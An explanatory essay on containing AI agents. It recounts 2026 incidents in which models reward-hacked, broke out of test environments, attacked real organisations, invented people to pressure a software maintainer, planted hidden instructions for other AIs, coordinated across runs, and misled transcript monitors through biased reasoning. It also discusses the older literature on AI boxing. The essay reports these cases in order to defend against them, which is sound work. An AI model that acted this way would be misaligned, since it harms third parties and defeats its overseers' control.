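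## Hijacked agents and misaligned agents

An agent can be hijacked when the steps of its task come from a stranger's text. But it can also do harm when it has read nothing hostile. Anthropic argues that a credential kept out of the sandbox can't leak from it, and that argument applies to both dangers.

An agent can send out only what it has or can obtain, whether it is hijacked or misaligned. A file permission or a firewall applies the same rule to every request, whatever prompted it. A filter that searches for prompt injections is less general, because a misaligned agent can do harm when there is no injection to find.

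The argument also holds only if the boundary has no flaw and its builder controls every credential that matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 partly by using credentials that were exposed on the public internet and that OpenAI had never held. Keeping OpenAI's own secrets out of the sandbox could not have prevented that, but a working limit on network access would have.

### Rules that expect an outside attacker

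Limits on files and network addresses apply equally to hijacked and misaligned agents. Separation by website is less suited to misaligned agents because it is designed to stop harm that comes from a particular site. A misaligned agent isn't following any site's instructions, so it may never trigger a rule about untrusted pages. For example, the extended same-origin rule that Trail of Bits proposed lets an agent send requests anywhere until it loads a page or a file. If the user has pasted a private contract into the conversation, a misaligned agent could publish it as its first action without breaking the rule.

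| Protection | Against a hijacked agent | Against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| File and network limits | Hold unless they have a flaw or allow a harmful path | The same |
| Extended same-origin rule | After loading a hostile page, the agent can send requests only to that page's origin, or to none | No limit until the agent loads something |
| Origin Sets | Keep the agent off irrelevant sites, if the gating function judges correctly | The same |
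| CaMeL | Hostile text can't add a step to the plan | The planning model may write a harmful step itself, though the policy on data still applies |
| GAAP | Private data goes only to parties the user has allowed | The same |
| Agents Rule of Two | An unsupervised agent that reads strangers' text must lack private data or the ability to act on the outside | An unsupervised agent may have both if its input is trustworthy |

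Keeping contexts apart still helps somewhat against a misaligned agent. An agent without access to the user's mail can't leak it, whatever it is trying to do. But that protection comes from withholding the mail, and it would be just as useful if no website were malicious.

### Harm done with permitted access

No boundary stops an agent from misusing access that its task requires. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of misconduct on real websites and servers. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

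In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. Claude submitted a tip saying it might have information about the case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

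Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A technical block on all forms would have stopped the tip, but also prevented many of the ordinary tasks Claude was there to try. A list of approved websites would have been incompatible with choosing pages at random.

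Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less severe than the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It attributes most of them to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is an effective boundary, but it also prevents the company from testing Claude on live websites.

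### Why OpenAI's agents attacked

Persistence also led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. No attacker was involved. OpenAI classifies the agents' search for test answers as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

Many of the tasks in the test, ExploitGym, may have been impossible. Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it had let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow.

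Isolation can make a task impossible. On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to break into the package server to reach the files. A stricter boundary can therefore lead a persistent agent to test it harder, which is a good reason to let agents report that they are stuck.

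Training seems to have encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no control for setting it. The agent took over the machine to change the time and was also rewarded.

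OpenAI later reviewed its models' written reasoning and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased over part of one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same during training, but serious forms of it, such as sharing data the agents weren't meant to share, became much more common.

A rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a more direct test. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

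OpenAI's agents had also been running without the instructions and tools that come with its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the production version of Codex, which includes instructions to stay within bounds, cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the baseline. If that reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the intrusion, up to seven would have taken part, though they might have achieved much less with so few others posting on the message board.

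Instructions may work better against this kind of misbehaviour than against hijacking. An attacker writes a prompt injection to override the developer's instructions, whereas only other agents seeking the same answers tried to talk OpenAI's agents out of following theirs.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

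In the prompt, Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude didn't have to escape from anything, and it used only basic attack methods. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real | What later tests found |
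|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued | It attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated and continued | It stopped reliably only when told outright that the target was on the public internet |
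| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually decided that the target was real and stopped | It continued the attack in most reruns |

Anthropic could reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This incident brought the total to seven runs.

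### Operational failure or misalignment

At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had instructions to attack, no stated limits on where to look, and a false assurance that nothing they could reach was real. Training exercises often include realistic companies and websites, so a target that looked real didn't clearly show that there had been a mistake. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest model decided to stop.

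The models' behaviour makes this hard to accept as the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated and spent most of a long run trying to get the package published. At one point it looked for money to buy a phone number so it could open an email account, which should have suggested that this was no longer part of the exercise.

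By September Anthropic had changed its mind and described two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that its target might be real, but it attacked about as often as before.

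Instructions also lost their effect quickly, whereas a network block doesn't weaken as a model gets further into a task. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest thing in its context, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it isn't clear how they would behave on the real internet.

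Both explanations are partly right. The models could attack real companies because the connection was open, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the models used the connection as they did because they were misaligned. Closing it would have protected these companies without making the models less likely to exploit the next mistake.

### The UK institute's test

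In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone being alert.

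No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. All the misconduct went through the internet connection that AISI had allowed. The connection also let separate runs cooperate. One agent posted public messages on the software site GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Agents in separate sandboxes may be able to share information through any website where they can post.

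An agent also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. If this had succeeded, a misaligned agent would have hijacked other agents. The owners of those agents could have used the same defenses as against any other prompt injection, without needing to know that the attacker was an AI.

Impossible tasks explain only part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

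AISI later recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

A company can't assume that the next model will be safer or more dangerous than the last. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its protective filters switched off, took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But in Anthropic's own simulation, its newest models behaved better than Mythos 5.

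After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they run, and that by October it could resume most of its work. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This is again the argument for isolation, made by an organisation that had previously trusted the models with an open internet connection.

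### The attacker inside the renderer

Browser designers had already prepared for a hostile insider, the renderer exploit attacker. Chrome's checks against that attacker don't rely on information the renderer supplies. Similarly, Claude Cowork's check for a session token doesn't depend on why Claude is making a request.

Chrome shuts down a renderer that requests another site's data, and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests now also have a similar safeguard. When a classifier detects that a model is aggressively probing its environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the signal is less clear than in a browser. AISI notes that agents often explore their environment to find out what they can use, so the classifier has to distinguish normal probing from excessive probing.

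The larger difference is the source of the threat. An attacker takes over a renderer through a particular page, so the renderers for other sites remain trustworthy and a new one is safe until it loads hostile content. A misaligned agent's tendencies come from its model, so every copy has them, and neither restarting the agent nor giving each website its own copy removes the problem.

OpenAI had to act on the model as well as the sandboxes. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads using the research models responsible and locked away the files that define them, except for one version that it found and shut down later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. This is like a browser maker discovering that its page-rendering software is itself hostile and withdrawing it from every user.

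The browser process doesn't interpret a page's arguments for access, but a model monitoring an agent may read the agent's reasoning and be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors on its three original incidents. Those that reviewed transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, and Anthropic is working to make the transcript reviewers harder to mislead.

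### When the insider can find unknown flaws

An ordinary browser attack uses a flaw that someone found beforehand. The hostile page can run only the code its author gave it, and the attack stops working once the browser's maker fixes the flaw. A capable agent can look for flaws from inside the sandbox, learn from each failed attempt and try something else. OpenAI repaired its package server in July, and within two days agents had found another previously unknown flaw.

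Agents can also exploit flaws that are already public. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently announced Linux flaw, and adapted a published attack to take control of the machine. Operators have less time to install security updates if the agents running on their systems can read the announcements too.

These abilities are still growing. AISI builds simulated networks to measure how well models can attack. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest network it has built so far. A sandbox that contained last year's models may therefore not contain this year's.

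But most of the incidents didn't require such skill. Anthropic's models got out through an open connection, and AISI's agents got out through one they were allowed to use. In August, Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. For most operators, checking that a boundary is switched on and correctly configured is probably still more useful than making it stronger.

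For agents with strong hacking skills, OpenAI recommends assuming that any single control may fail and adding others that work independently. Such independence is hard to achieve. OpenAI's network controls were separate from its sandboxes, but the package server still provided a way around them.

Companies now also use models to test the sandboxes meant to contain them. Anthropic asks organisations that run risky cybersecurity tests to have the model try to escape the sandbox first. It asks them to do this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is developing similar tests that run regularly, since an unrelated change to a system can open a new gap. A stronger model, or the same one given more time, may find flaws that these tests miss.

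### The older debate on confining AI

Researchers discussed how to confine an AI long before models could use a browser. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an "oracle", a highly intelligent system that can act only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate the people who read them. Cutting off the computer's other connections would not stop a person from carrying out its plan.

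In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy considered how developers could safely test a highly capable system before using it. During a test, the system might have an incentive to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. They therefore looked for ways to build a container that would be safe even if nobody knew the system's goals.

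Some of these concerns came true in 2026. OpenAI's agents tampered with the systems used to test them, and Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a person, though its target was an outside programmer rather than one of its operators. Another concern was that models would copy themselves out, but none tried to in Anthropic's three original incidents.

Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get answers to a test. Much of the older debate concerned systems that might pursue goals of their own, but a model can cause serious harm just by persisting with an exercise. Developers therefore need containment well before they build a system with its own goals.

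People now also want more from AI than an oracle can provide. An oracle has one narrow channel to guard, while an agent is useful because it can change files, install software and use websites, and each of these permissions is another possible way out. At Anthropic and Irregular, the people in charge failed because nobody had checked that the box was closed, not because a brilliant machine talked someone into opening it, as early writers had feared.
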